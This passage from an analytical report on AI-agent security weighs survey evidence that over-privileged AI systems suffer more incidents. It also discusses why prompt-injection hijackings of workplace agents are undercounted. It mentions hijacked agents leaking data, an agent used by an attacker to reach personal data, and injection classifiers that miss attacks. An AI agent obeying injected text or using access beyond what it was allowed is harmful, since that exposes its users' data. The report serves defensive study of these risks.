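The breach resembled the theft of a master key from a contractor. It doesn't fit any of the three kinds of failure, since nobody hijacked the agent and the agent made no mistake. Familiar measures such as narrower permissions, tokens that expire sooner and regular removal of unused connections would have reduced the loss. Customers would still have had most of what they wanted from a chat tool.

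### Incident rates and privilege

If wider access causes more harm, companies that give AI systems too much of it should report more incidents. Teleport (2026), which sells software that controls access to computer systems, surveyed 205 senior security and platform staff, such as chief information security officers. A much larger share of the organisations that gave AI systems too much access reported an AI-related incident than of those that did not.

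| Organisations compared | Incident rate in the first group | Incident rate in the second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged AI / least privilege | 76% | 17% | 4.5 |
| Confident in their AI deployments / not confident | 72% | 33% | 2.2 |
| High / low reliance on static credentials | 67% | 47% | 1.4 |

Teleport concluded that privilege was the "single most predictive factor" it found, ahead of industry and organisational maturity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. The confidence figures come from Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026).

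Teleport's press release describes the result as 4.5 times more incidents, but the percentages are shares of organisations, so a company with one incident counts the same as a company with 20. The definition of an incident was also broad. BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Threat* reports that 59 per cent of organisations had reported or suspected an AI-related security incident, which need not involve an agent or a prompt injection.

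If the two privilege groups cover everyone and the overall figure of 59 per cent uses the same definition, about 146 organisations had over-privileged AI and 59 had least privilege. Only about ten of those 59 organisations had an incident, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 8. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the figure of 4.5 is not precise.

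Other explanations are harder to dismiss:

- Large companies have more systems, more people and more agents. They may have more incidents for that reason, and also find it harder to keep permissions narrow.
- Companies that manage permissions carefully probably also install updates and train staff. Their low incident rate could be due to this general care.
- A company that has an incident usually investigates, and may discover then that its AI had too much access. A similar company without an incident may never look, and may report that its permissions are fine.
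- Companies differ in how well they detect incidents. Careful companies may notice more of them, in which case the true difference would be larger than the survey suggests.

The link between confidence and incidents is indirect. Confident companies may use AI more, which gives them more chances to have an incident, or they may be careless. If heavier use explains part of this link, it could also explain part of the link between privilege and incidents.

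A single hidden factor, such as company size, could fully explain the ratio of 4.5 only if it were strongly linked to both excess permissions and incidents. Large companies would have to be at least 4.5 times as common in the over-privileged group as in the other, and at least 4.5 times as likely as small companies to have an incident. That seems unlikely. But several factors together could explain the ratio, and this reasoning doesn't apply to companies that notice excess permissions only after an incident.

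The coding experiment by Bouras and colleagues is the better evidence that access itself matters, because narrower permissions stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded under broad ones. Teleport's survey of real companies is consistent with that result, but it can't show how much of the difference in incidents would disappear if companies with over-privileged agents cut those agents' access. A survey that recorded permissions and then counted incidents over the following year would be more convincing.

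### What the counts leave out

Calculating the risk of a hijacking would require the number of successful attacks and the number of times agents read text from outsiders, and neither number is public. John cites Microsoft data showing that more than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents, but that figure counts a company with one agent that books meeting rooms the same as a company with 1,000 agents reading email. Nudge counts agents but not the tasks they do.

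The few confirmed losses are also hard to interpret because a hijacking becomes public only if the company notices it, traces it to the agent and discloses it. If, to use invented figures, companies noticed half of all hijackings, traced a fifth of those to the agent and disclosed a tenth of those, only 1 per cent would become public, and two known cases would imply about 200 hijackings. If the shares were 90, 90 and 50 per cent, two known cases would imply only about five. Nudge found that logs often show the employee instead of the agent, which suggests that tracing is a particular weakness, but nobody has measured it.

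Reporting laws fill only part of the gap. In the European Union, a company must normally tell a regulator when a breach puts personal data at risk. This duty depends on what data was lost, not how the attacker got it. If a hostile email made the purchasing assistant leak steel prices, the manufacturer might not have to report it under that law.

Some reports that mention agents do not describe attacks on them. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The agent appears to have been the attacker's tool, so the case does not belong in a count of hijacked workplace agents.

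Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect cases, but they depend largely on what companies, researchers and journalists have already published. The quality of the entries also varies, and the OECD marks its summary of the Bankrbot theft as AI-generated. Most of the other figures come from companies that sell security products, such as Nudge, Teleport, NordLayer and Zenity. These companies have information that outsiders lack, but they also gain customers if the problem looks serious.

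The companies that run the assistants are best placed to count attacks properly. Microsoft, for example, could publish how many Copilot tasks read email from outside the customer's organisation, how many of those emails its injection classifier flagged, and how many attacks the classifier missed but Microsoft found later. An independent auditor could check the figures without seeing the emails. The count would still include only the attacks that Microsoft eventually detected.
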